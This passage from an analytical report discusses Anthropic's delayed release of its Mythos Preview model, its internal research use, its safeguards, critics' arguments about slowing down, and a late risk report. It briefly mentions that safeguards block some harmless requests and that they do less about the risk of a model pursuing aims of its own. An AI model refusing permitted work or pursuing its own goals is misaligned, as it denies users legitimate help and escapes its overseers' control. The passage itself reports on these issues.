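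However, the delay was short, and rivals influenced how Anthropic used it. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so software companies had to fix the flaws in their software quickly. It wanted to release Fable 5 "both safely and quickly", and it accepted that the safeguards would block some harmless requests so that it could release the model early. In April it also released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, which Quartz (2026) describes as Anthropic's most capable generally available model at the time.

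Anthropic kept using Mythos Preview for its own research while withholding it from the public. In March it asked 130 of its research staff how much the model helped them, and they typically answered that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was lower, but the model was still helping it build the next ones. In the terms used for the historical cases, the company used the delay for safety engineering and control while continuing its buildup.

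Most of the new safeguards protect against people misusing the model and do less about the risk that a model will pursue aims of its own. In its report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model the best-aligned it had trained, but warned that its methods "could easily be inadequate" for much more advanced systems. Anthropic also found it alarming that the world seemed on track to build superhuman AI without stronger ways of keeping the whole industry safe.

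Critics ask why a company that believes this does not slow down. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that sceptics see such warnings as a way to attract regulation while Anthropic keeps racing. According to EM360Tech, the company answers that a slowdown would have to involve several developers and that no company should stop alone. That is a reasonable position for a company with close rivals, but it does not settle how long Anthropic would stop if it had no close rivals.

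Anthropic's record on smaller promises is mixed. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a critic's post, argues that the February policy required it to publish an account of the model's risks within 30 days of certain kinds of internal use. If that rule applied from 24 February, the account was due on 26 March, and Anthropic published it twelve days late.
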